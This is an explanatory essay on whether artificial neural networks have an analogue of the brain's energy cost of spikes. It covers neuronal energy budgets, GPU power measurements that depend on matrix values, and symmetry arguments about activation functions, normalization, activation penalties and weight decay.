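# Whether artificial neural networks face an analogue of the brain's energy cost on neural activity

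## The energy cost of firing, and what would count as an analogue

Neurons in the brain signal to one another with spikes, brief electrical pulses that run from the cell body along the axon to the synapses, the contacts with other cells. Each spike uses some of the brain's limited energy. This is one possible explanation for why many individual neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, such as the direction an animal is facing or its position relative to an object. The brain may use the least energy if each thing it represents has its own neuron, which fires only for that thing.

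Artificial neural networks roughly follow this arrangement. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and outputs another number, its activation. Some units respond to a single recognisable thing, such as the units in image classifiers that detect curves. But the units don't fire, and most of the computation is dense matrix multiplication, in which a chip performs the same multiplications and additions whether the activations are zero or very large. So either artificial networks lack the pressure that energy use puts on the brain's activity, or something else in their construction or training exerts a similar pressure.

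### What a spike costs

A resting neuron keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane and most potassium ions inside. During a spike, sodium rushes in and potassium flows out, and molecular pumps then have to move both back. Each pump cycle expels three sodium ions and uses one molecule of ATP, the compound that cells use as fuel. The spike also makes other cells use energy, because it releases the transmitter glutamate at synapses. Glutamate opens channels that let sodium into the receiving cells, which then have to pump it out.

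In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) added up these ion flows for rodents, and later estimates build on their budget. Sending one spike through all the branches of a typical neuron uses about 384 million ATP molecules. The spike reaches about 8,000 synaptic terminals, and about a quarter of them release transmitter, which uses another 328 million. Keeping the neuron and its supporting glial cell at rest takes 444 million a second. At an average of four spikes a second, the spikes themselves account for 47% of signalling energy, their effects on receiving cells for 34%, and the resting state for 13%.

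*Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) revised that split. The older budget multiplied the theoretical minimum of sodium entry by four, a factor taken from the squid giant axon. Recordings from mammalian cortical neurons gave a factor of 1.24. With that change, the spike's share of signalling energy falls from 47% to 21%, and the receiving side's share rises from 34% to 50%. Both kinds of energy use occur only when a neuron fires, so the total share that scales with firing changes less, from roughly 87% to about 80%, including the smaller amounts used to release and recycle transmitter.

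Working out how far energy limits firing requires comparing the energy each spike uses with the energy available. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, did this for the human cortex. He estimated that a spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times the rat figure, because human neurons have longer axons and dendrites and more synapses, about 17,500 each. From measured glucose consumption, he calculated that the cortex makes about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP a minute, about half of which goes to the ion pumps. Maintaining neurons and glia at rest takes most of that half, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ a minute for spikes. This is enough for each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons to fire an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or about one every six seconds. If a strong signal is ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, only 1 neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, even if all the others are silent.

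The figure is less precise than it looks, because it depends on subtracting one large uncertain number from another. If the pumps use 40% of the cortex's energy, the sustainable rate drops to 0.02 spikes per second; at 60% it rises to 0.30. When Lennie shifts several assumptions toward lower energy use at once, he gets 0.94, which would allow about 1 neuron in 53 to be active at once. The squid correction would reduce his estimate of the energy per spike by roughly a quarter and raise his best estimate of the rate to about 0.22. For visual cortex under strong stimulation, one of the regions that uses the most energy, he estimates between 1 in 25 and 1 in 63, so even the highest of these estimates leaves the great majority of neurons quiet.

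The 2001 budget gives a much larger share of active neurons, up to 15%, but that figure is an optimum, whereas Lennie's 1 in 312 is a limit set by the energy supply. Attwell and Laughlin's 15% is the share at which a code conveys a given message with the least energy, when active cells fire four times a second. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) repeats the 15% as the most that the brain's energy supply can support, which the original calculation does not show. Lennie also gives an optimum, between 1% and 4%. It is lower because his active neurons fire at 50 spikes a second, and when each active neuron uses more energy, the most efficient code has fewer of them. The energy supply could not support even that share across the whole cortex. If 3% of neurons fired strongly in each active region, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active at once.

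The calculation behind the 15% also gives a reason to doubt the simple story that each thing has its own neuron. Suppose a brain has to signal which one of 100 conditions holds. Let R be the energy a neuron uses at rest and A the extra energy it uses when active. With one neuron per condition, the brain keeps 100 neurons and fires one, which uses 100R + A. It could instead fire two neurons at a time out of 15, because 15 neurons make 105 different pairs, and use 15R + 2A. When R and A are equal, the second code uses about a sixth as much energy. When active neurons fire four times a second, A is about 6.4R, and two out of 15 is the most efficient code available. Attwell and Laughlin find that the one-neuron code uses less energy only when active cells fire more than about 60 times a second, or 600 times a second if there are 1,000 conditions.

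In that winning code, each neuron belongs to 14 of the 105 pairs, so it fires for as many as 14 unrelated conditions. The code is sparse, meaning few neurons are active at once, but no neuron stands for a single thing. Earlier work on the blowfly retina also suggests a reason to divide a message among several cells, because weak, low-capacity pathways use less energy per bit than strong ones. In that work, Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson estimated in 1998 that transmitting one bit takes about 10⁴ ATP molecules at a chemical synapse and between 10⁶ and 10⁷ for spikes, figures that Ramos and colleagues repeat. Pressure to save energy therefore does not by itself produce neurons with one meaning each, and the proposal needs an additional factor.

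### Two units and two features

The activations of a layer form a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per unit. With two units, the vector is a point on a plane, and each unit is one of the plane's two axes. A feature is some property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions. The more of a feature the input contains, the further the point moves along that feature's direction, which doesn't have to line up with an axis.

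Suppose two features, x and y, vary independently between 0 and 1. In the aligned code, the first unit carries x and the second carries y, so the vector is (x, y). Rotating this vector by 45 degrees gives ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). Rotation preserves all lengths and angles, and a later layer can recover x and y exactly by rotating the vector back. But each unit now mixes both features. An input with x = 1 and y = 0 gives (1, 0) in the aligned code and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated one.

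*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) uses a case like this to explain why real neurons might end up aligned. It adds the constraint that a firing rate cannot go below zero. In the turned code the first unit carries x − y, which is negative half the time, so the unit needs a baseline high enough to keep it at zero or above. Maintaining that baseline takes extra spikes. If x and y are uniformly distributed, the aligned code has an average total activity of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The turned code, baseline included, averages 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, which is 41% more activity for the same information.

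Whittington and Dorrell note that the result holds only when the inputs come close enough to filling the square of possible combinations of x and y (theorems on nonnegative firing give the exact condition). It doesn't contradict the two-out-of-15 code, because the two calculations make different assumptions. Attwell and Laughlin let the number of neurons vary and allow only one condition to hold at a time, whereas here the number of neurons is fixed and both features can be present together. An artificial network looks more like the second case, since its designers choose the number of units before training starts. But the likeness is far from perfect, because two units are enough for two features to have one each, while a large network may well represent many more features than it has units, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Some units then have to serve several features, however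 heavily activity is penalized.

### What makes an axis special in a network

A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and then applies a function f to each entry, giving f(Wx). A common choice of f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike matrix multiplication, an elementwise function gives the coordinate axes a special role. For example, ReLU changes (1, −1) into (1, 0), which a 45-degree rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, we can't apply an arbitrary rotation to the activations at that point and preserve the network's function by adjusting the neighbouring weights.

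A basis is the set of axes used to write down a vector. It is privileged if something about the network or its training treats those axes differently from other directions. In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues give the example of feed-forward layers in transformers (the design behind most current language models), because these layers apply a function to each coordinate separately. They add that a privileged basis may encourage features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it, and superposition is one reason they may not.

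The same reasoning gives the opposite answer for another vector in these transformers, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum: the initial vector for a piece of text, plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. Suppose we multiply every writing matrix by a rotation R, so that the stream h becomes Rh, and multiply every reading matrix by the inverse rotation, Rᵀ. A layer that used to compute Wh now computes WRᵀRh, which equals Wh, so the model behaves as before even though the stream's coordinates have changed. The argument leaves out normalization, a rescaling step before each reading, because the neighbouring weights can absorb most of it.

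If the stream has no special axes, its features should point in arbitrary directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that in a stream with d coordinates, such a feature would contribute on the order of 1/√d of its magnitude to each one, or a little under 3% in the paper's 1,280-coordinate model. A feature that sits almost entirely on one coordinate would therefore be a sign that something had broken the symmetry.

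### The puzzle and four questions

The aligned code used less energy in the two-neuron picture because each neuron used energy for its own firing. A chip that multiplies a vector by a two-by-two matrix performs four multiplications and two additions whether the vector is (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) or (0, 0). *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) states that CPUs and GPUs have no energy expenditure analogous to that of neural tissue, and that conventional hardware executes every operation regardless of the strength of the connection. This claim is mainly about weights, but a zero activation doesn't remove any operations from a dense multiplication either.

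In the terms of the brain's energy budget, a dense layer has a fixed cost for each unit (R) but no extra cost when a unit is active (A). If A is set to zero in the problem of representing 100 conditions, the code that uses the least energy is the one with the fewest neurons. That code has nine neurons, with four firing at a time, so each neuron fires for nearly half of the conditions. Wider layers in artificial networks likewise take more computation, which counts against giving every feature its own unit.

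That would settle the matter if operations were the only thing with a price. They may not be. The power that a chip draws can depend on the values it handles, some systems skip zeros, and parts of the training procedure put a price on activations that has nothing to do with energy. An activation cost, in the broad sense, is any price in energy, time or training loss that depends on the values of the activations. Four questions help to tell whether a given candidate could do what the price of spikes may do in brains:

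1. Does it grow with a unit's activation?
2. Does it depend on the choice of axes?
3. Does it affect training, whether through the loss, a hard limit or the choices of designers?
4. Does it concentrate a feature on few units, or spread it over many at low values?

A penalty can grow with activation without favouring activity concentrated in a few units, and two units are enough to show this. If the penalty is the sum of the squared activations, it is the same for (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), because the sum of squares is the squared length of the vector, which rotation doesn't change. Whittington and Dorrell identify this as the only form of regularisation that leaves rotational symmetry intact. If the penalty is instead the largest single activation, rotation does change it, but it is smaller for (0.71, 0.71) and so favours spreading activity across units. The sum of the activations, which is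 closer to the energy used by spikes, is smaller for (1, 0).

Whether an energy cost affects training is the easiest of these to overlook. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. If large activations make a chip draw a few more watts, the electricity bill rises but the loss stays the same, so training produces the same network as it would on a chip without that quirk. The extra power affects a training run only if someone adds it to the loss or if a power limit rules out some activations, much as Lennie's fixed energy supply rules out a cortex in which most neurons fire at once. Energy use can also shape networks more slowly, in a way that is harder to measure. Engineers who keep the designs that use less energy can build a preference for certain activations into the architecture, even if energy use doesn't affect any single training run. Evolution could have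 played the same role in brains.

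## Power measurements: does a dense multiplication cost the same whatever the values?

Changing the values in a dense multiplication doesn't change the number of operations, but it can change the energy and time they take. On graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large neural networks, multiplying some matrices draws two thirds more power than multiplying others of the same size. The time usually stays the same unless the chip is already at its power limit.

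### Why the values affect the energy

A digital chip stores a number as a row of bits, and each bit is a voltage on a wire, high for 1 and low for 0. Holding a voltage steady takes little energy. Changing it takes more, because the chip has to charge or discharge the wire and the transistors connected to it. Engineers write the power that goes into these changes as

P = αCV²f

Here f is the clock frequency, V is the supply voltage, C is the capacitance (the charge the circuit needs for each volt), and α is the share of the circuit that changes state in each clock cycle. *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to estimate the power of neural networks. A chip also leaks some current all the time, whatever it computes. If the clock and voltage stay fixed, the numbers in a matrix can affect power only through α.

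In four-bit arithmetic, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000. If a multiplier receives a 7 and then an 8, all four input bits flip, although the values differ by only one. If it receives 15 (1111) a thousand times in a row, none of them flip. A multiplier that keeps receiving the largest possible number can therefore use less energy than one whose input alternates between two mid-range numbers.

The size of a number still affects power somewhat, because small positive whole numbers leave the upper bits at zero. In *Layer-wise Weight Selection for Power-Efficient Neural Network Acceleration*, Fang, Zhang and Huang (2025) simulated the circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The circuit's power rose almost steadily with the number of bits that differed between successive totals, and changes that reached the highest bits used the most power.

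Changes of sign also take a lot of energy. In the usual format for signed integers, −1 is a row of ones, so moving between small positive and small negative numbers flips nearly every bit. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues counted an average of 36 flips when a chip multiplies two signed four-bit numbers and adds the product to a 32-bit total. With nonnegative numbers the average is 24. ReLU already makes the activations nonnegative. To avoid multiplying by negative weights, the researchers split each layer into a positive and a negative part and subtract one result from the other. This reduces the energy used without changing what any unit represents.

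Large models mostly use floating-point numbers, which store a sign, a string of digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Doubling such a number changes only the exponent, so the link between size and bit flips is even weaker.

### Measurements at full speed

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of 16,384 by 16,384 double-precision (64-bit) numbers on an Nvidia A100, a GPU with a 400 W limit. The chip drew about 239 W when every entry was 2.0 in one matrix and 0.5 in the other. When the entries were random numbers between 0 and 1, it drew about 398 W, or 67% more. Multiplying the random matrices was also slightly slower, at 18.6 trillion operations a second against 19.4 trillion. On a 64-core AMD processor the gap was smaller, with 188 W for random entries against 158 W for constant ones,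 and the speed didn't change.

The matrix of 2.0s drew less power even though 2.0 is larger than anything in the random matrices. What it lacked was variation.

Bhalachandra and colleagues set half of each matrix to zero and filled the other half with random numbers. The chip drew less power when the zeros were grouped in large blocks, but when zeros and random numbers alternated as finely as possible, it drew as much as it did with no zeros. They then replaced the random numbers with a single repeated value. Power dropped sharply when each value filled whole rows and columns, but the chip still drew nearly 400 W when the two values alternated in a fine checkerboard. They concluded that the energy depends more on how the values change from one row or column to the next than on the values themselves.

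This is a serious problem for the analogy with neurons. A zero activation in a dense multiplication saves energy only if the numbers passing through the same circuit just before and after it are similar, whereas a silent neuron saves the energy of its spikes whatever the neurons around it are doing.

Gregersen, Patel and Choukse varied the matrices more systematically in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024). They used a version of the A100 with a 300 W power limit and multiplied matrices of 2,048 by 2,048, the largest power of two that didn't repeatedly push the chip to that limit. They tested 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers, 16-bit numbers on the chip's dedicated matrix circuits, and 8-bit integers. Changing the matrices' contents changed power by up to 38%, while the running time for each format stayed constant to within microseconds.

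Some of the matrices held random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. Widening the distribution, which makes the typical entry larger, had no significant effect on power. Moving its centre away from zero lowered power in the floating-point formats, probably because numbers such as 100.3 and 101.1 share a sign, an exponent and their leading digits, so fewer bits change from one to the next. Power also fell when the entries came from a small set of distinct values.

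In another test, each matrix started as one number repeated throughout. Power rose as the experimenters randomized more of the bits in its entries, whether they began with the most or the least significant bits. Sorting a random matrix lowered power, even though the matrix still held the same numbers. Sorting both matrices so that small entries were multiplied by small entries lowered it further.

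Replacing random entries with zeros also reduced power, even though the program still carried out every multiplication. But in sorted matrices of floating-point numbers, adding zeros at first increased power, presumably because scattered zeros break up runs of similar numbers. Power peaked when 30 to 40% of the entries were zero. The main trends also appeared on Nvidia's V100 and H100, and more weakly on the older RTX 6000.

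Gregersen and colleagues hypothesize that bit flips explain why power varies with the values. In their experiments, power tended to fall when the two matrices had more bits in common and when the entries contained fewer 1s. Neither they nor Bhalachandra and colleagues counted flips inside a GPU. The physics and the circuit simulations support this explanation, but activity elsewhere in the chip, such as in its memory, may also contribute.

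The matrices in both studies were also artificial. In a useful layer, activations vary between units and between inputs, so they resemble random matrices more than constant ones. The gap between two trained networks of the same size is therefore probably much smaller than 67%.

### How energy turns into time

When a GPU reaches its power limit, it lowers its clock frequency and voltage until it is back within the limit, so the same multiplication takes longer. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, approximate the running time of a program at the limit as the energy it uses divided by the power limit. On an Nvidia B200 with a limit of 1,000 W, a multiplication that uses 0.4 joules takes about 0.4 milliseconds. They rewrote the program for one such multiplication so that it used 0.6% more clock cycles but 5.6% less energy, and it ran 5.19% faster.

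That saving came from moving less data around the chip. In *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026) found the same effect on H100s, where moving less data let the clock run faster and raised throughput by up to 3%. The power limit applies to total power, so saving energy through the values of the numbers should also let the clock run faster.

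Ujeniya (2025), in *Power/Frequency characteristics of compute bound codes on A40, A100 and H100 GPU*, tested dense multiplication with matrices of random numbers, steadily increasing numbers and a single constant. On an A40, all three drew the full 300 W, but the constant matrices ran at the highest clock frequency and finished first, while the random ones finished last. On an A100, all three ran at 1,410 MHz but drew different amounts of power. On an H100 limited to 500 W, the speeds differed again. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, measured power differences of up to 100 W between constant and random data on H100 and H200 chips. In their tests, a large dense multiplication reached every power limit they set, from 200 to 700 W.

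Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI found the effect by accident, as they report in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. They were comparing two ways of running part of a language model, and one looked faster. However, one version had normally initialized weights, while the other used whatever values were already in memory. The advantage disappeared once both used the same kind of weights. They then timed an ordinary dense multiplication and a grouped multiplication, which handles eight separate matrices in one call, on an Nvidia B300, and changed only the values of the weights.

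| Weight values | Grouped multiplication | Dense multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random, bell curve | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random, uniform | 31.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
| Random sign, fixed size | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| One constant | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

Zero weights cut the time by 39% for the grouped multiplication and 21% for the dense one. Tao and colleagues don't conclude that the chip skips zeros, because the public interfaces for these operations don't guarantee such a shortcut. Constant weights sped up the grouped multiplication a great deal but the dense one hardly at all, which we would not expect from a simple count of bit flips. The dense times differ by only about 7% across the three kinds of random weights.

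These figures come from one run with five timed calls per case, and the team didn't record power or clock frequency, so the power limit is a plausible but unproven cause. In a separate test that held B300s at their power limit, the median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and throughput fell from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion operations a second, but that test varied the matrices' shapes, not their values. The timed calls in the original run were also very short, and Liu and colleagues found that a B200 can exceed its limit for the first few hundred milliseconds of heavy work, drawing about 1,100 W, although even then a program's energy use governs how long it takes.

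Many workloads never reach the power limit. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), a study of language models generating text, notes that a power limit has no effect on a workload that stays below it. Ujeniya and colleagues found that an H100 needs only about 350 W to use its full memory bandwidth, and that an image model they ran stayed just under the chip's 700 W limit. For these workloads, values that flip fewer bits reduce electricity use but don't make the computation faster.

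### Whether this resembles the cost of a spike

In the A100 experiment, power fell by 40%, from 398 watts to 239, when the matrix entries stopped varying. Inoue and colleagues' statement that GPUs have no energy expenditure analogous to that of neural tissue is therefore too strong if it means that the energy is the same for all values. The drop is still smaller than the share of the brain's signalling energy that scales with firing, which is 80% or more in the rodent budgets.

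But a GPU uses this energy when values change, whereas a neuron uses it when it is active. So a stream of identical large activations is among the inputs a GPU can multiply with the least energy, even though a neuron that fires steadily at a high rate is among those that use the most. Larger activations don't reliably increase power use, and in Gregersen and colleagues' floating-point tests, shifting the numbers upward reduced it.

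The energy used depends on the choice of axes, because rotating a vector changes the bits that represent it. If most features are absent from most inputs, a code with one feature per unit contains many zeros, and rotating it replaces many of them with varied nonzero numbers. Gregersen and colleagues' results for unsorted matrices suggest that the rotated code would use somewhat more power. This is the best argument that saving energy favors concentrating features on few units, but the effect is unreliable. Finely scattered zeros did not reduce power use in Bhalachandra and colleagues' test, and a moderate number of zeros increased it in the sorted matrices. Having every unit output the same nonzero number would also use little power, even though this spreads activity as widely as possible and carries no information.

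The energy also changes if an engineer reorders a layer's units and rearranges the neighbouring weights to match, even though each unit still represents the same features and the network computes the same function. Gregersen and colleagues propose sorting neurons in this way to save power. So an engineer who wanted to reduce this energy would have little reason to change which features each unit represents.

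Training doesn't optimize it either, because the loss doesn't include the extra power. A chip that reaches its power limit slows down but makes the same update to the weights. The limit therefore doesn't rule out any activations, whereas in Lennie's account the brain's energy supply rules out some patterns of firing. A training run with a fixed deadline might complete fewer updates if its values flip more bits, but no individual update would favour activations that flip fewer.

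Designers could still have an influence, since they might compare several networks and keep the fastest. For dense multiplications with realistic values, the differences due to the values are likely to be a few percent, and other differences between the networks could easily outweigh them. Designers have more to gain from software that skips zeros, or from chips that compute only when a signal arrives, because these remove operations.

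Designers can also train a network to use less energy on bit flips. Fang and colleagues used their simulated energy figures to restrict which weight values an image classifier could use, then retrained it. Estimated energy fell by up to 58.6%, and accuracy fell by 2 to 3%. However, the restriction applied to the weights and did not penalize active units.

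## Symmetry arguments: which costs and operations depend on the choice of axes

The energy a chip spends on flipping bits depends on the choice of axes, but it doesn't affect training. To test whether a part of the network that does affect training gives single units a special role, we can rotate the activations, adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, and check whether the output or the loss changes. If neither changes, that part doesn't favour features that line up with units.

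### Linear layers

The rotation argument for the residual stream applies to any two consecutive matrices. If a network computes W₂W₁x, then for any rotation matrix R we can replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ, which rotates the hidden activations but leaves the output unchanged.

The same substitution works with any invertible matrix M, as long as M⁻¹ replaces Rᵀ. Elhage and colleagues make this point about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. M can stretch or skew the activations as well as rotate them, so the function a linear network computes determines neither the scale nor the axes of its hidden activations.

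Plain gradient descent doesn't favour any axes either. If we rotate the initial weights, the gradients rotate with them, so the network remains a rotated version of the original throughout training. When the initial weights are independent draws from the same bell curve, a rotated starting point is as likely as the original, so each trained network is as likely as any of its rotations. This argument fails for the widely used Adam optimizer, which scales the step for each weight separately.

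### Activation functions

Most networks apply an elementwise function σ between the matrices. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of axes made before σ can be undone after it. These are the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x, because the next layer can then undo B.

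If σ leaves its input unchanged, every invertible matrix qualifies. For nearly any other function, A can only reorder the units and multiply each one by a number. To see why, suppose A mixes two units, so that σ(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) = b₁σ(x₁) + b₂σ(x₂). Taking the derivative with respect to x₁ gives

a₁σ′(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) = b₁σ′(x₁)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on x₂, but the left-hand side does unless one of the a's is zero or σ has the same slope everywhere. So if σ's graph isn't a straight line, the two sides can't always be equal when the units are mixed, and a rotation generally mixes them.

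The allowed multipliers depend on the activation function. ReLU allows any positive number, since ReLU(3x) = 3ReLU(x). The tanh function allows only 1 and −1. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, allows only 1, so reordering is its only symmetry. Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the unit axes are the only finite set of directions that stays the same under all the changes ReLU allows.

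One experiment tested the theory on a small image classifier. After the classifier was trained, the inputs to one ReLU layer were transformed, the network was frozen up to that point, and the later layers were retrained for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation reordered and rescaled the units than when it was a random rotation.

Transformers apply no elementwise function to some of their coordinates. An attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, multiplies the vectors it reads by one matrix, averages the results across positions and multiplies by a second matrix. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that only the product of the two matrices affects the output. As in a linear network, any invertible linear change to the coordinates between the matrices therefore leaves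 the output the same, provided the matrices are adjusted to match.

### Normalization

Transformers also rescale the residual stream before passing it to each layer. Many use RMSNorm, introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019), which divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. This divisor depends only on the vector's length, so rotating the vector before RMSNorm has the same effect as rotating it after.

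*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rotation argument for the residual stream still holds when a transformer includes RMSNorm. Its compression method rotates the stream to put the most important directions first, then deletes the last coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while preserving 99% of its performance on tasks given without worked examples. The rotation alone does not change the model's output, so the loss in performance comes from the deletion.

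RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the next matrix can absorb the gains. If g is the vector of gains, multiplying by diag(g) and then by W is the same as multiplying by the single matrix W diag(g). The gains therefore need not make the axes special in a finished network. During training, however, they are separate parameters, one per coordinate, so updates to them can treat the axes differently from other directions.

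LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry. This removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1). For example, it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), but if we first rotate (1, 0) by 45 degrees to get (0.71, 0.71), the subtraction gives (0, 0). LayerNorm therefore singles out one direction, but that direction is an equal mixture of all the units, so it gives no reason for a feature to align with any particular unit. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this exception by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, after which the stream can be rotated freely.

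BatchNorm, which is common in image classifiers, depends on the axes. It rescales each unit separately, using the unit's mean and standard deviation over a batch of inputs. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and each has its own unit. BatchNorm makes both standard deviations 1. If we first rotate the activations by 45 degrees, both units have a standard deviation of about 1.58, and BatchNorm divides both units' activations by that number. The first feature then remains twice as strong as the second. But BatchNorm doesn't penalize activity, so its dependence on the axes doesn't by itself favour giving each feature its own unit over spreading features across units.

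### Costs on activations

Suppose training adds a penalty of Σ|hᵢ|ᵖ to the loss, where hᵢ is the activation of unit i and p > 0. Setting p = 1 gives the L1 penalty, and p = 2 gives the L2 penalty. A ReLU network could reduce any such penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate, so a fair comparison has to keep the length of the activation vector fixed. RMSNorm fixes this length, except for the effect of its learned gains.

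Let the vector h have length 1, and let sᵢ = hᵢ² be unit i's share of the squared length. The shares add up to 1, and the cost is Σsᵢ^(p/2).

- If p is below 2, the exponent is below 1, and raising a fraction to such a power makes it larger. The cost is therefore more than 1 unless a single unit has the whole share. The cheapest vector lies on an axis.
- If p = 2, the cost is the sum of the shares, which is always 1.
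- If p is above 2, raising a fraction to the power p/2 makes it smaller, so a vector on an axis has the highest possible cost. The cost is lowest when all units have equal shares.

When k units share the length equally, the cost is k^(1 − p/2). Here are the results for four units, including the largest single activation, which is the limit of the cost's pth root as p grows.

| Cost | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) | Favours |
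|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values, p = 1 | 1 | 2 | One unit |
| Sum of squares, p = 2 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Sum of fourth powers, p = 4 | 1 | ¼ | Many units |
| Largest activation | 1 | ½ | Many units |

The differences grow with layer size. Spreading a feature over 100 units multiplies the L1 penalty by 10 and divides the fourth-power penalty by 100.

An energy cost therefore need not favor the neuron axes over other directions. If a neuron's energy use grew with the square of its activity, rotating the population's activity wouldn't change the total energy used, and saving energy alone would give no reason for a feature to have its own neuron. The energy used by spikes is closer to proportional to activity (p = 1), since each additional spike uses about the same amount.

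The rule compares single vectors, but a real code has to represent many combinations of features. Suppose the features x and y from the earlier example are spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can compare the average costs of the aligned code and the code turned by 45 degrees, once with negative activations allowed and once with a baseline that keeps every activation at zero or above.

| Average cost | Aligned | Turned, negatives allowed | Turned, with baseline |
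|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| Sum of squares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

When negative values are allowed, the turned code has a slightly lower L1 penalty, because x and y are usually both well above zero. The aligned vector is therefore spread over both units, and turning it concentrates most of its length on one. If each feature is independently absent more than about 12% of the time, the aligned code has the lower penalty instead.

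Whether activity can fall below zero matters more here than the shape of the cost. A sum-of-squares cost alone does not depend on the choice of axes, but it favours alignment with them when activity cannot be negative.

Whittington and Dorrell classify biological constraints by the symmetry they break. Costs on firing and on strong connections break scale symmetry, because trading weaker activity for stronger synapses now changes the total cost. Requiring firing rates to be non-negative breaks rotational symmetry, as does every cost except the quadratic one. Constraints that differ between neurons, such as the length of wiring each needs or its genetic cell type, break permutation symmetry. They affect which neuron represents a feature and can place neurons with similar roles near each other, but they aren't needed to explain why a feature has its own neuron.

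### Weight decay

Weight decay is a standard penalty on the sum of a network's squared weights. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses the fact that rotating a matrix leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged. In a linear network, RW₁ and W₂Rᵀ therefore have the same penalty as W₁ and W₂ for any rotation R. Weight decay limits how far the network can stretch its activations but does not penalize rotating them.

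Adding ReLU changes this, as Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, explain. Let w be the vector of a unit's input weights and v the vector of its output weights, with lengths ‖w‖ and ‖v‖. If we multiply w and the unit's bias by a positive number γ and divide v by γ, the network's function stays the same. The unit's contribution to the penalty becomes

γ²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/γ²

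The unit's contribution is smallest when γ² = ‖v‖/‖w‖, which makes the two lengths equal and the contribution 2‖w‖‖v‖. For example, a unit whose input and output weights have lengths 4 and 1 contributes 17. Rescaling both lengths to 2 reduces the contribution to 8.

If training reaches a minimum of the loss plus the penalty, each unit's input weights w and output weights v must have equal length, because otherwise rescaling the unit would lower the total. With the usual factor of one half, weight decay is therefore equivalent to a penalty of ‖w‖‖v‖ for each unit. We can set every input length to 1 by moving the scale into the output weights, which leaves a penalty of Σ‖v‖. Because these lengths are not squared, the penalty resembles L1 applied to whole units, and it tends to reduce the output weights of many units to exactly zero. Parhi and Nowak trace the result to 1998, though it became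 well known only after researchers rediscovered it in 2015.

This penalty affects training and depends on the choice of axes, but it doesn't depend on how active a unit is. A unit that is active for every input incurs the same penalty as a unit with equally large weights that is almost always silent. The closest counterpart in the brain's energy budget is the energy used to maintain a neuron and its connections, not the energy used by its spikes.

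Weight decay also doesn't necessarily lead a network to represent each feature with a single unit. Theus and colleagues count splitting a unit into several weaker copies among ReLU's symmetries. Two copies at half strength together compute the same thing as the original and have the same total penalty, ½ + ½ = 1. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, trained 200 ReLU units with weight decay on four data points. Long after the network had fitted the data, the directions of the input weights gathered into two tight groups. The remaining training errors, rather than the coordinate axes, determined these directions. Weight decay had reduced the number of different features, but many units could still represent the same one.

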